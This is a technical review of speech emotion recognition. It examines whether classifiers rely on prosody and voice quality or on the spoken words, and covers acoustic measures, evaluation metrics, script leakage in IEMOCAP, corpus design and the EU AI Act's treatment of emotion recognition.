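# Do speech emotion classifiers listen to the voice or the words? Explaining their use of prosody and voice quality

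## Words, prosody and voice quality in speech emotion recognition

Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the task of predicting a speaker's emotion from a recording of speech. A speech emotion classifier is a program that does this. It outputs the name of an emotion or a position on a scale, such as unpleasant to pleasant. Companies run these programs on customer calls, among other uses.

Suppose a woman says "You came home early" twice. The first time, she speaks quickly and loudly, and her pitch leaps on the last word. The second time, she speaks low and slowly, and her voice creaks at the end. Most listeners would hear pleasure in the first and something like suspicion in the second, although the transcripts are identical. The words in the transcript are the recording's lexical content. Everything else in the voice is called paralinguistic cues. These include laughs and sighs, but the two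 main groups are prosody (the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech) and voice quality (how the vocal folds sound apart from pitch and loudness, for example breathy, creaky or tense).

The two recordings may also differ in their channel conditions, which are properties of the recording rather than the speaker. If she spoke the first sentence in a quiet kitchen and the second over the phone from a stairwell, the background noise and echo would differ. A classifier can learn to rely on these conditions by accident. If most of the sad recordings in a training corpus come from one room, that room's reverberation predicts sadness in that corpus but not elsewhere.

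Not all authors separate voice quality from prosody. Macary, Tahon and colleagues (2023), in *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition*, count it as part of prosody, along with intensity, intonation and rhythm. The distinction is useful when researchers edit recordings, because software can flatten the pitch of a sentence while leaving its breathiness largely unchanged.

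### Measuring the cues

The vocal folds open and close in nearly regular cycles during vowels and other voiced sounds. Most of the measures below are based on the length or peak amplitude of each cycle.

| Cue | Group | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental frequency (F0), which listeners hear as pitch | Prosody | F0 = 1/T, in hertz, where T is the length of one cycle in seconds. Software typically finds T by sliding the waveform along itself until the two copies match best |
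| Intensity, which listeners hear as loudness | Prosody | 10 · log₁₀(mean of x² ÷ p₀²), in decibels, where x is the sound pressure and p₀ a fixed reference pressure |
| Speech rate | Prosody | Number of words (or syllables) ÷ duration |
| Jitter | Voice quality | Mean absolute difference between the lengths of neighbouring cycles ÷ mean cycle length |
| Shimmer | Voice quality | Mean absolute difference between the peak amplitudes of neighbouring cycles ÷ mean peak amplitude |
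| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Voice quality | 10 · log₁₀(r ÷ (1 − r)), in decibels, where r is the correlation of the waveform with itself one cycle later |

If four cycles last 5.00, 5.05, 4.98 and 5.03 milliseconds, their mean length is 5.015 milliseconds and F0 is about 199 hertz. Neighbouring cycles differ by 0.05, 0.07 and 0.05 milliseconds, an average of 0.057, so the jitter is about 1.1%. For the harmonics-to-noise ratio, a correlation of 0.99 gives 20 decibels and a correlation of 0.5 gives zero, where the regular part of the sound and the noise carry equal energy.

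None of these numbers measures emotion alone. Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, measured pitch in Chinese, German and English recordings and converted it to semitones, the steps of the musical scale. Across the three languages, angry speech averaged 4.8 semitones above neutral speech and happy speech about 4.6, while sad speech hardly differed from neutral. But emotion explained only about 8% of the variation in mean pitch. Sex and, to a much lesser extent, language explained most of the rest. In the English recordings alone, emotion had no significant effect on mean pitch. A raw pitch such as 199 hertz is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who is speaking.

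The other cues also have problems. Intensity depends on how far the speaker is from the microphone. Background hiss lowers the harmonics-to-noise ratio much as a breathy voice does, so this measure of voice quality can reflect channel conditions instead without anyone noticing. Geng and colleagues' method of computing speech rate requires someone to count the words.

### Three generations of classifier

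The oldest kind of classifier works directly from measurements like these. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, measures pitch, energy and other properties in each frame, and then summarises each property over the whole recording by its mean, its spread and similar statistics. This gives a fixed-length list of numbers, and a simple classifier such as a support vector machine learns which combinations of values go with which emotion. Researchers have standardised these lists, and Macary and colleagues name two common ones, GeMAPS and ComParE, which both aim to capture prosody. They also note that the most popular spectral features, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (a compact description of how energy spreads over low and high frequencies), are widely used because they are robust to noise, although they were not designed to capture prosody or emotion.

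A classifier of this first kind receives little information about the words. The spectral features differ between an "ee" and an "oh", but averaging them over the whole recording discards the order of the sounds, and therefore nearly everything a transcript would contain.

The second generation replaces the hand-made list with a pre-trained speech encoder, a large neural network trained on a great deal of speech before researchers introduce emotion labels. Three widely used encoders, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, learn to predict what belongs in short hidden stretches of a recording from the surrounding sound. The Whisper encoder comes from a system trained to transcribe speech. All four pass a recording through a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the layer below, and produce a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for about every 20 milliseconds. To predict emotion,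 researchers usually average the vectors over time and train a small output layer on top.

Geng and colleagues used a simple version of this design in one experiment. They took three wav2vec 2.0 encoders, one each for Chinese, German and English, froze their weights, and trained only an output layer that maps 768 numbers to four emotions. This layer has roughly 3,000 weights, while the encoder has tens of millions. They used 400 recordings per emotion from a corpus in each language and tested each encoder layer separately to find which gave the best predictions. Earlier work had suggested the middle layers would.

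Such a system can use words even though it never receives a transcript. A network trained to fill gaps in speech does better if its vectors distinguish speech sounds, and better still if they reflect which sounds and words tend to follow which. Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, so its encoder had to capture the information a transcript requires. The English encoder in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, a public model named wav2vec2-base-960h, was also trained on transcription. At least much of the lexical content is therefore available to the output layer. Training adjusts that layer's weights to reduce errors on the emotion labels, and nothing in the procedure favours pitch over vocabulary. If "ridiculous" appears mostly in recordings labelled "angry", and the vectors reflect the word, the weights will shift towards using it to predict that label.

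Audio language models are the third generation. An encoder, often Whisper's or a similar one, turns the sound into vectors. A connecting layer converts these into the form in which a language model normally receives text, and the language model then generates an answer to a written question such as "What emotion does the speaker express?" These models can rely on the words even more easily than earlier ones. The language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing which words go with grief or delight, and much of its training on audio consists of tasks like transcription and translation, for which tone of voice hardly matters. A user can ask the model why it answered "sad", but the explanation is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

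### Emotion labels and accuracy scores

Categories are the more familiar kind of label. The psychologist Paul Ekman's "Big Six" are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. SER experiments often use only four categories. Geng and colleagues, for example, classified speech as angry, happy, neutral or sad. Other researchers rate emotions on scales, usually valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how activated the speaker is) and dominance (how much in control the speaker is). For example, anger and joy are both high in arousal but far apart in valence. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, but they differ in dominance. Some researchers create a scale for a specific task. Macary and colleagues had three people continuously rate 303 French call-centre conversations on a scale from frustration to satisfaction.

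The labels experimenters choose affect what they can learn about the roles of voice and words. Macary and colleagues cite earlier work in which acoustic features predicted arousal better and linguistic features predicted valence better. A single score over all emotions can hide this difference. The labels also reflect both voice and words, because annotators normally hear them together. This is true of IEMOCAP, the English corpus of acted dialogues that provides much of the evidence.

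The plainest score for categories is overall accuracy, the share of recordings that the classifier gets right. It misleads when one emotion dominates. In PAVOQUE, a corpus of German speech by a single male actor, more than half of the recordings are neutral. Researchers therefore often report average recall, which in SER usually goes by the name of unweighted accuracy (UA). Recall for one emotion is the share of the recordings with that label that the classifier identifies, and UA is the plain mean of the recalls:

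UA = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) ÷ K, for K emotions.

Weighted F1 also accounts for false alarms. Each emotion gets an F1 score, F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), where R is recall and P is precision, or how often the classifier is correct when it assigns that emotion. Weighted F1 is the average of these scores, weighted by each emotion's share of the recordings.

A classifier that labels every recording "neutral" would have an overall accuracy of 70% on a test set of 70 neutral, 10 angry, 10 happy and 10 sad recordings. Its UA would be 25%, the same as guessing at random among the four emotions, and its weighted F1 would be 0.58. The names of these measures cause some confusion in the literature. Geng and colleagues report "unweighted accuracy" but define it as overall accuracy. This makes little difference in their case because they drew equal numbers of recordings for each emotion, so the two measures nearly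 coincide.

For scales the usual score is the concordance correlation coefficient, which Macary and colleagues use:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ ÷ (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here x is the prediction and y the human rating, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between them. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Predictions that rise and fall with the ratings but are consistently too high score lower on this measure than on ordinary correlation. Macary and colleagues also retrained one of their systems with different random starting weights, and its score ranged from 0.873 to 0.911. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between a classifier that uses words and one that uses sound is therefore weak evidence that either is better, unless the experimenters have repeated the training.

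### Present, decodable, used

A classifier's high score does not show how it recognized the emotions. Much of the disagreement over whether classifiers rely on the voice or the words comes from confusing three claims about a cue. The cue may be present in the recording, meaning that it can be measured there. It may be decodable from the model's internal states, the vectors that the network computes on the way to its output. Or the model may use it, meaning that changing the cue alone would change the output. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

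Geng and colleagues found that angry and happy speech had higher pitch than neutral speech in their material. These measurements show only that the difference was present, though a classifier could in principle use it. Geng and colleagues also take their encoders' performance as a sign of the potential value of such acoustic features in emotion processing. That may well be right, but the encoders could have reached the same accuracy by using something else in the same recordings.

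Macary and colleagues trained networks on transcripts and on sound, and found that the transcripts predicted satisfaction better and generalized best to unseen conversations. They had selected calls with lively pitch and at least slightly emotional vocabulary, so both kinds of cue were present. This finding, too, is about what the conversations contain, and it does not show that a network that receives only the sound uses the words.

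To test whether a cue can be decoded from a model's internal states, researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, on those states. The probe learns to predict the cue, such as whether the pitch is high or low, or which word the speaker is saying. If it succeeds on new recordings, and does clearly better than the same probe on an untrained network, the states contain information about the cue. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form too complex for a small probe to decode. It may also be missing from the states even though the cue is present in the recording. For example, an encoder that has learned to transcribe may discard the pitch of a vowel, since spelling in a language like English does not depend on it.

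A probe's ability to decode a feature from an encoder's output doesn't show that the classifier uses that feature. Let h be the vector that the encoder produces for a recording, and let the score for "angry" be w·h, where w holds the weights of the output layer and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose that raising the pitch by one step adds a fixed vector v to h. A probe can then recover the pitch by measuring how far h extends in the direction of v. The same step changes the score for "angry" by w·v. If w is perpendicular to v, this change is zero, so pitch has no effect on the score however accurately the probe can recover it.

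Ordinary test recordings rarely reveal whether a classifier relies on the voice or the words. Angry people tend to choose angry words and raise their voices, so a classifier that used either cue would score well. Researchers have to separate the cues, for instance by editing the sound, by having a synthetic voice speak emotional sentences neutrally, or by using incongruent speech, in which the words suggest one emotion and the voice another.

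### Practical and legal consequences

A classifier that relies on words makes the same mistakes as text sentiment models, which are programs that judge whether a piece of writing expresses a positive or negative attitude. These mistakes often involve irony or people quoting someone else's anger. The classifier may label a caller who sighs "oh, wonderful, another form" as pleased, and one who describes a funeral in an even voice as sad. A buyer who believes they have paid for voice analysis has no reason to watch for these errors, and could have got much the same result from a transcript, perhaps at lower cost.

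Whether a classifier uses the voice or the words may also matter legally in the European Union. The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". It defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics (both definitions are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical and safety purposes. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the ban to 2 February 2025 and gives the example of a call centre that tracks its employees' anger with webcams and voice recognition.

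Using the same technology on customers is legal but "high-risk". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify as high-risk a system that gauges callers' satisfaction from vocal tone, pitch and volume. Detecting a raised voice or a whisper counts as emotion recognition only if the system infers an emotion from it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission agreed in principle in May 2026 to move the deadline for meeting the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

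The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, which do not bind the courts, exclude the inference of emotion from written text, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. A classifier that takes in a voice but decides by the words is harder to place. One can argue that it falls under the definition whatever happens inside it, because it processes a recording of a person's voice in order to infer emotion. Against this, one can argue that its inference rests on what the person said, which is no more a bodily characteristic than a letter would be. The first reading looks safer, because the definition depends on the system's purpose, and the Commission's call-centre example describes an input and an intended use without including any test of what drives the output. A developer who wanted the system to count as text-based would do better to transcribe the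 speech and discard the sound. Even that may not be enough, since a transcript is not obviously "written text" in the sense of the guidelines, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban reaches a meeting transcription tool that infers emotions as a secondary function.

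## What the words alone predict in IEMOCAP and other corpora

The simplest way to measure how much the words reveal about a speaker's emotion is to train a classifier on transcripts alone. Researchers usually compare its score with those of a classifier trained on the sound and a fused classifier, which receives both. The results depend on the corpus at least as much as on the classifiers. Transcripts give no clue to the emotion in some corpora and always reveal it in at least one. Many of the published comparisons use IEMOCAP, whose design considerably inflated the scores of text classifiers.

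### The design of IEMOCAP

IEMOCAP is short for "interactive emotional dyadic motion capture database". Busso, Bulut and colleagues made it at the University of Southern California and describe it in *IEMOCAP* (2008). They recorded seven professional actors and three drama students in five sessions, with a different woman and man in each. A session lasted about six hours, and the finished corpus contains about twelve hours of dialogue.

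The motion capture hardly matters for SER, except that it required each pair of actors to perform its material twice. The cameras tracked markers on only one actor's face at a time, so the pair moved the markers to the other actor before the second performance.

Roughly half the material comes from plays. Busso and colleagues read more than a hundred ten-minute plays and chose three, each with a female and a male role, to cover five target emotions: happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state. The actors memorized the scripts. For the other half, they improvised on eight short scenarios, which also had target emotions. In one, someone tells a friend about getting married. In another, an airline has lost a passenger's bag and offers $50 in compensation. The actor playing the passenger aimed for anger, and the one playing the airline employee stayed neutral.

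The team cut the dialogues into 10,039 turns (stretches in which one actor speaks), 5,255 from the plays and 4,784 from the improvisations. An average turn lasts 4.5 seconds and contains about 11 words.

The category labels came from the votes of six students, three for each turn, rather than from the target emotions. The students watched the video with sound and in order, so they could judge by the face, the voice, the words and the earlier dialogue. They chose one or more of anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, surprise, frustration, excitement and neutral, or wrote in something else. A turn received a label if one emotion got more votes than any other. This happened for 74.6% of all turns, 83.1% of those in the improvisations and 66.9% of those in the plays.

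Busso and colleagues also report Fleiss's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of annotator pairs who chose the same label for a turn, and Pₑ is the share expected if annotators picked labels at random in the corpus's overall proportions. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is 0.27 for the whole corpus, 0.34 for the improvisations and 0.20 for the plays. Merging happiness with excitement and putting the rare fear, disgust and surprise under "other" raises the overall figure to 0.35. Busso and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on the plays to characters drifting from one emotion into another, whereas each improvisation aimed at a specific emotion.

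Six of the actors later labelled their own improvisations, and on average they matched the majority label only 60% of the time. The outside annotators matched it 79% of the time, but this comparison favours them because their own votes had decided the majority. Two further annotators rated most of the corpus for valence, arousal and dominance on scales from 1 to 5. Their ratings were much more consistent for valence (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect consistency) than for arousal or dominance (0.61 each).

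A classifier that receives only the sound or only the transcript therefore has to predict the label from less than the annotators had.

### The usual four classes

Few researchers use all of IEMOCAP's labels. The most common version keeps neutral, happy, sad and angry turns and counts "excited" as "happy". *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023), which reviews how researchers use IEMOCAP, lists 5,531 turns in this version: 1,708 neutral, 1,636 happy, 1,103 sad and 1,084 angry. They amount to about seven hours of speech.

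Merging "happy" and "excited" nearly triples the size of the happy class. *GatedxLSTM* (2025), which presents a classifier for text and sound, leaves out the excited turns, and only about 595 of its remaining 4,490 turns (13%) are happy. There is a decent case for merging the labels, because when the majority label was "happy", individual annotators chose "excited" 18% of the time, and the reverse was almost as common.

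The four-class version also makes the task easier by dropping every turn on which the annotators failed to agree. It leaves out frustration too, which accounts for about a quarter of the labelled turns and which the annotators often confused with anger. A classifier used on customer calls would have to handle a lot of frustration.

### How repeated scripts give away the label

All five pairs of actors performed the same three plays, and because of the markers they performed them twice. The corpus can therefore contain up to ten recordings of a line, spoken by five different actors. Dividing the 5,255 scripted turns by ten suggests about 525 distinct lines. The story determines what the character feels at each line, so recordings of the same line will tend to have the same label.

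Suppose one of the plays contained the line "I found it in your coat", spoken by the woman at the height of a quarrel. (The line is invented.) A researcher tests a text classifier as follows:

1. The researcher holds back session 5 for testing and trains on sessions 1 to 4. No speaker appears on both sides.
2. The training data contain eight transcripts of the line, two from each of four actresses. Say that six of them have the label "angry".
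3. The classifier adjusts its weights so that this sequence of words predicts anger. It has no need to work out why finding something in a coat would upset anyone.
4. In session 5 a fifth actress speaks the line twice. The transcripts match the ones in training, the classifier answers "angry", and it is probably right.

A lookup table of lines and labels would do just as well. The line contains no emotional vocabulary, and the classifier would have no basis for labeling it correctly in a different play, where a delighted child might say it about a present. The classifier scores high because it has memorized the plays, so its score is weak evidence of how well words predict emotion in general.

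Splitting by speaker doesn't prevent this because all the speakers perform the same material. The scripted half forms a grid of three plays by five sessions, and every line in a held-out session also occurs in the other four. To keep both speakers and lines separate, one has to test on a single cell, such as play 3 in session 5, and train on the eight cells that share neither its play nor its session. The other six cells are unused, which may be one reason few people do this.

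Some researchers discard the plays. Tripathi, Ramesh and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Discriminative Features using Center Loss and Reconstruction as Regularizer*, did so for a classifier that received only sound, because the script text correlates strongly with the labels and the network might learn the language content. This removes the repeated lines, but a classifier can probably still link topics to emotions, such as lost luggage to anger and a proposal to happiness, because all the pairs improvised on the same eight scenarios. Discarding the plays also changes the mix of emotions, since they contain much of the corpus's anger. Anger makes up 12% of the turns that Tripathi and colleagues kept, compared with the figure of about 25% that *GatedxLSTM* reports for the same four labels with the plays included.

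### Results with separate speakers and scripts

Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, measured the effect of the repeated lines. (The work first appeared in 2020.) They used cross-validation, which means dividing the corpus into parts called folds, training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and rotating. They made five folds in three different ways:

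- **At random**, ignoring who speaks and what they say.
- **By speaker**, with one session in each fold.
- **By speaker and script**, with one session in each fold as before, but testing only on the third play and keeping that play out of training.

Their text classifier used BERT, a language model that represents each word as a vector that depends on the surrounding words. They froze BERT and trained a small network on its vectors. Their audio classifier was also a small network, but it had no pre-trained encoder. Every 10 milliseconds it received pitch, loudness, jitter, shimmer, the harmonics-to-noise ratio and 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, along with the change in each since the previous frame.

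The text classifier's scores were far too high with random folds and with folds split by speaker, compared with its score when training and test data shared neither speakers nor scripts. The audio classifier benefited from random folds, where it had already heard the test speakers, but once the speakers were separated, separating the scripts too made hardly any difference. It had trained on the same repeated lines as the text classifier but apparently could not exploit them, so it probably did not recognise them. This finding does not carry over to classifiers built on pre-trained encoders, whose vectors contain much more information about the words.

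Bad folds also made the wrong size of text network look better when Pepino and colleagues compared a small and a large version of each network. A large network can memorise more of the plays, which lowers its score only when the test contains a play it has not seen.

An earlier paper with this flaw is *Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2019). Heusser, Freymuth and colleagues trained BERT on IEMOCAP transcripts with random folds, and it beat their audio classifier by more than 16 points. Guessing would give a UA of 25% in every row of the table. For Pepino and colleagues, the last column gives the score of the best of four fused classifiers.

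| Study | Corpus and folds | Text, UA | Audio, UA | Both, UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heusser and colleagues | IEMOCAP, random | 69.1% | 52.6% | 71.0% |
| Pepino and colleagues | IEMOCAP, by speaker and script | 55.2% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
| Pepino and colleagues | MSP-Podcast, by speaker | 51.0% | 45.7% | 59.1% |

The text classifier's advantage on IEMOCAP disappears when the training and test data share no speakers or scripts. Audio then scores 0.8 points higher than text, but this gap is too small to show that audio is better, since the audio score alone varied by about two points when Pepino and colleagues changed the random starting weights. Adding sound to the text also made a larger difference, raising the score by ten points for Pepino and colleagues, compared with only two for Heusser and colleagues.

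The drop from 69.1% to 55.2% does not measure the effect of the folds exactly, because the two rows differ in other ways too. Heusser and colleagues adjusted BERT's weights during training and left out the excited turns. Pepino and colleagues compared the folds within a single study, which is cleaner evidence, and found an effect in the same direction. But all their test turns come from one play, and they chose settings such as the length of training by looking at IEMOCAP results, which they admit may have made the scores optimistic.

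They also repeated the text experiment with GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so "sad" is represented identically in "I am very sad" and "I am not sad at all". The score on IEMOCAP fell from 55.2% to 47.8%, so reading words in context helps a text classifier considerably on plays it has not seen in training.

### Evaluation practice since then

A review by Antoniou and colleagues found no common way of testing on IEMOCAP. Many studies still had the same speakers in the training and test sets, some tested only on the improvisations, and some kept "excited" but dropped "happy". Sharing speakers can raise the measured accuracy. Wang, Boumadane and Heba reported an overall accuracy of 79.6% for their HuBERT classifier with random folds and 73.0% with separate speakers. Gat and colleagues reported 81.0% and 74.2% for theirs.

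Antoniou and colleagues then tried to reproduce nine systems with public code. They confirmed the results of five but could not get three others to run. The ninth, by Zhu and Li, fell from a published accuracy of 73.7% to 63.8% under their recommended protocol. Antoniou and colleagues attribute the fall to the happy turns, which Zhu and Li had left out. Unlike the original test, the recommended protocol also keeps training and test speakers separate, so both changes probably contributed.

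That protocol uses the four classes with "excited" merged into "happy", and ten folds with one test speaker each. It is a clear improvement over random folds, but the same scripts still appear in training and test data, and the test speaker's partner is in the training or validation data. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a project to standardise SER tests, points out that the actors often talk over each other, so one actor's turns can contain the other's speech. It therefore keeps both members of a pair on the same side of the split.

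More recent work has mostly continued to split IEMOCAP by session. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes a "standard partition" that assigns whole sessions to training, development and testing, without separating the plays. *GatedxLSTM* assigns whole dialogues at random to prevent leakage. But two performances of the same play count as two dialogues, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set.

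Automatic checks can miss this too. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) compared the complete text of each IEMOCAP test dialogue with the training dialogues and found no duplicates. With the same check, it found that 134 of 1,000 test dialogues in DailyDialog, a corpus of written conversations, also occurred in training. But the check only detects dialogues that match from the first word to the last, so it misses two performances of the same play if an actor drops a single word or the team divided the turns differently.

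Readers of any IEMOCAP result, including the classifier explanations in later sections, should therefore check whether the test included the plays and whether the same plays were in the training data. This matters as much for audio classifiers with strong encoders as for text classifiers.

### Transcripts and sound in MELD

MELD consists of lines from the television series *Friends*, each labelled with one of seven emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness or surprise. The actors work from scripts, but unlike the IEMOCAP pairs, they do not all perform the same scenes.

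Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, challenged the view that how people speak matters more for recognizing emotion than what they say. The study processed sound and text as similarly as possible. For the sound, Combei took vectors from a large wav2vec 2.0 model. For the text, Whisper transcribed the recordings, and DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT, converted the transcripts into vectors. In both cases, Combei froze the large models, averaged the vectors over each recording, and trained the same small network on the result. Combei used the development data to choose the best model and layer for each.

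On the test data, the transcripts gave a weighted F1 of 51.5% and the sound 49.3%. On the development data, the figures were 51.7% and 48.9%. Combei reports no repeated runs with different starting weights, and a gap of two to three points could easily come from chance or from the choice of encoder.

Transcript quality made a much bigger difference. When Combei replaced Whisper's output with MELD's manual transcripts, the weighted F1 rose to 60.9%. The paper gives this number while discussing development results but does not name the split, so the natural comparison is with 51.7%, and any comparison with the audio test score needs a caveat. If the splits match, transcription errors lowered the score by about nine points, several times the gap between text and audio. MELD is noisy and its recordings last only 3.6 seconds on average, so one wrong word can remove most of the evidence. Removing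 noise before transcription reduced the best text score on the development data to 48.8%, probably because the software distorted the speech that Whisper had to transcribe.

Audio language models can identify emotions from a transcript with or without the sound, and they need no training on the corpus. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-audio both ways on MELD, and adding the sound made its answers worse. With a short prompt, the model identified 59.7% of the emotions from the transcript alone and 58.0% from the transcript and sound together. With a longer prompt that listed cues for each emotion and explained how to resolve conflicts between words and voice, it identified 60.6% and 54.0%. The drop may be due to a weakness of the model rather than to the *Friends* dialogue in MELD,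 since a system that used sound well could ignore it when it didn't help.

### Fixed sentences and sentences written for one emotion

Several corpora keep the words from predicting the emotion by having every actor speak the same neutral sentences in every emotion. RAVDESS includes the sentence "Kids are talking by the door", which *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) also uses as neutral text in a benchmark that puts words and voice in conflict. CREMA-D has 91 actors and 12 sentences, according to *EMO-Debias* (2025). Its raters also judged the audio without the video, so unlike IEMOCAP it has labels that the actors' faces couldn't influence. The German corpus EmoDB also repeats the same sentences across emotions. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) modelled their corpus on IEMOCAP, with scripted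 and improvised parts, but replaced the plays in the scripted part with fixed sentences that suit any emotion, to isolate the voice from the context.

| Corpus | Speakers | Size | Origin of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 actors | 1,440 spoken recordings | Fixed sentences, repeated in every emotion |
| EmoDB | 10 speakers | 535 recordings | Fixed sentences, repeated in every emotion |
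| CREMA-D | 91 actors | 7,442 recordings | 12 fixed sentences, repeated in every emotion |
| THAI-SER | 200 actors | 27,854 recordings | Fixed sentences, and improvisation |
| eNTERFACE'05 | 43 speakers | 1,287 recordings | Sentences written to express a particular emotion |
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors | 10,039 turns | Three plays, and improvisation |
| MELD | Cast of *Friends* | 2,610 recordings in the test set | Television scripts |
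| MSP-Podcast, version 1.12 | 3,513 speakers | 324 hours | Podcasts |

It is easy to prove that a transcript is useless when each sentence occurs equally often in every emotion. A text classifier has to give all recordings of a sentence the same label. That sentence then adds to the recall of one emotion and to no other. Add up the contributions of all the sentences, and the recalls for the K emotions sum to exactly 1:

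R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K = 1, so UA = 1 ÷ K.

Chance accuracy for the six emotions in CREMA-D is 16.7%, and no language model can do better from the words alone. Combei similarly argues that a text classifier trained on RAVDESS would get the same sentence with several labels and learn only noise.

eNTERFACE'05 is at the other extreme. Its authors wrote each sentence to express a particular one of six emotions. Jing and Laban trained a simple classifier on vectors that represent the sentences, and it reached an average F1 of 1.00, a perfect score. The corpus contains a closed set of sentences, so the classifier had already seen the test sentences with their labels, as happens with the plays in IEMOCAP. GPT-audio, which received only the transcripts and no training on the corpus, got 82% right. The missing 18% gives a rough idea of the difference between recognising a sentence and judging the emotion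 from its meaning. On MELD and on CMU-MOSEI, a corpus of people giving their opinions in online videos, the simple classifier reached only 0.27 and 0.24.

Even when the sentences are fixed, classifiers can use other shortcuts, such as relying on speakers they heard in training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) retested seven classifiers from five papers on RAVDESS, EmoDB and SAVEE, a small English corpus with four speakers. They ran each classifier once with the same speakers in training and test, and once with separate speakers. Accuracy was lower with separate speakers in every case, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The largest drop was on SAVEE, from 88.1% to 25.0%.

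Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that the models had memorised the speakers, but this needs some qualification. Every actor in these corpora records every emotion, so the speaker's identity predicts the emotion no better than the sentence does. A model can, however, memorise how a given actor sounds when angry. Some of the original studies had also made copies of the recordings with shifted pitch or added noise before dividing the data, so their test sets contained near-duplicates of training recordings. Removing these accounts for part of the drop.

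The classifier that held up best was a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder with a small network on top. When the training and test speakers were different, it still reached 89.9% on EmoDB, where guessing gives 14.3%, and 70.8% on RAVDESS. The fixed sentences gave no clue to the emotion and the speakers were new, so the encoder's vectors must contain enough paralinguistic information to identify acted emotions quite well. A classifier trained on such sentences cannot learn to use words, but the same design trained on IEMOCAP, where words do predict the label, may come to depend on them.

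Good results on fixed sentences may also fail to transfer to ordinary conversation because people there choose their own words. An actor given a sentence about children and a door has to express anger entirely through the voice, but someone who can say "I'm furious" may not need to raise their voice at all.

### Podcasts and other natural speech

MSP-Podcast, the main English corpus of natural emotional speech, consists of clips from freely available podcasts. At least five annotators rate each clip for arousal, valence and dominance on scales from 1 to 7 and also choose an emotion category (*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, 2026). The corpus keeps growing, and *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) puts it at about 409 hours.

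These speakers had no script, so a text classifier cannot benefit from repeated lines as it can in IEMOCAP, where five casts performed the same scripts. Pepino and colleagues trained on about 12,000 clips from an early version of the corpus and tested on 50 speakers who did not appear in training, using transcripts from Google's speech recognition. Text scored 51.0% and audio 45.7%, whereas on IEMOCAP text had lost its advantage and the two had tied. Macary and colleagues also found that transcripts predicted the ratings of French customer calls better than sound did. In ordinary speech, people often say what they feel, and many express it only mildly in their voices.

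The fused classifiers did better still, at up to 59.1%, so the acoustic features and the words were not interchangeable. Text outperformed audio, but Pepino and colleagues compared a language model pre-trained on a huge amount of text with a small audio network trained from scratch, and they had chosen the settings on IEMOCAP. The result therefore shows that podcast words are informative, but not that they are more informative than podcast voices.

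### What audio classifiers could be doing with the words

A text classifier's score measures how well one model predicts emotion from the words, and a better model may score higher. As with the French customer calls, the score does not show whether a separate classifier trained on sound uses the words.

The gain from combining text and sound is slightly better evidence of what an audio classifier uses. If the classifier only decoded words, adding its output to a good text classifier should help only a little. The ten-point gain that Pepino and colleagues found on IEMOCAP is therefore some evidence that their audio network used the voice, as is the fact that repeated scripts made little difference to its performance. The gain is not conclusive, though, because two imperfect classifiers that use the same information can still correct some of each other's errors.

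It is unclear how far classifiers with pre-trained encoders rely on the voice rather than the words. Antoniou and colleagues list a later system by Pepino, Riera and Ferrer that uses wav2vec 2.0 and scores a UA of 67.2% on IEMOCAP with folds by speaker, about 11 points above the 56.0% that the small audio network reached on unseen scripts. The encoder may capture prosody and voice quality better than hand-made features do. It may also help the classifier recognise emotional words, or even the scripts, since folds by speaker leave the same scripts in the training data. Any or all of these could explain the higher score, and the accuracy figures don't show which. The same doubt applies to the audio side of Combei's comparison on MELD. Its best vectors came from layer 26 of a 48-layer encoder, and Combei suggests that the middle layers capture emotionally relevant phonetic features. Phonetic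 features distinguish speech sounds, so they can also help to distinguish words.

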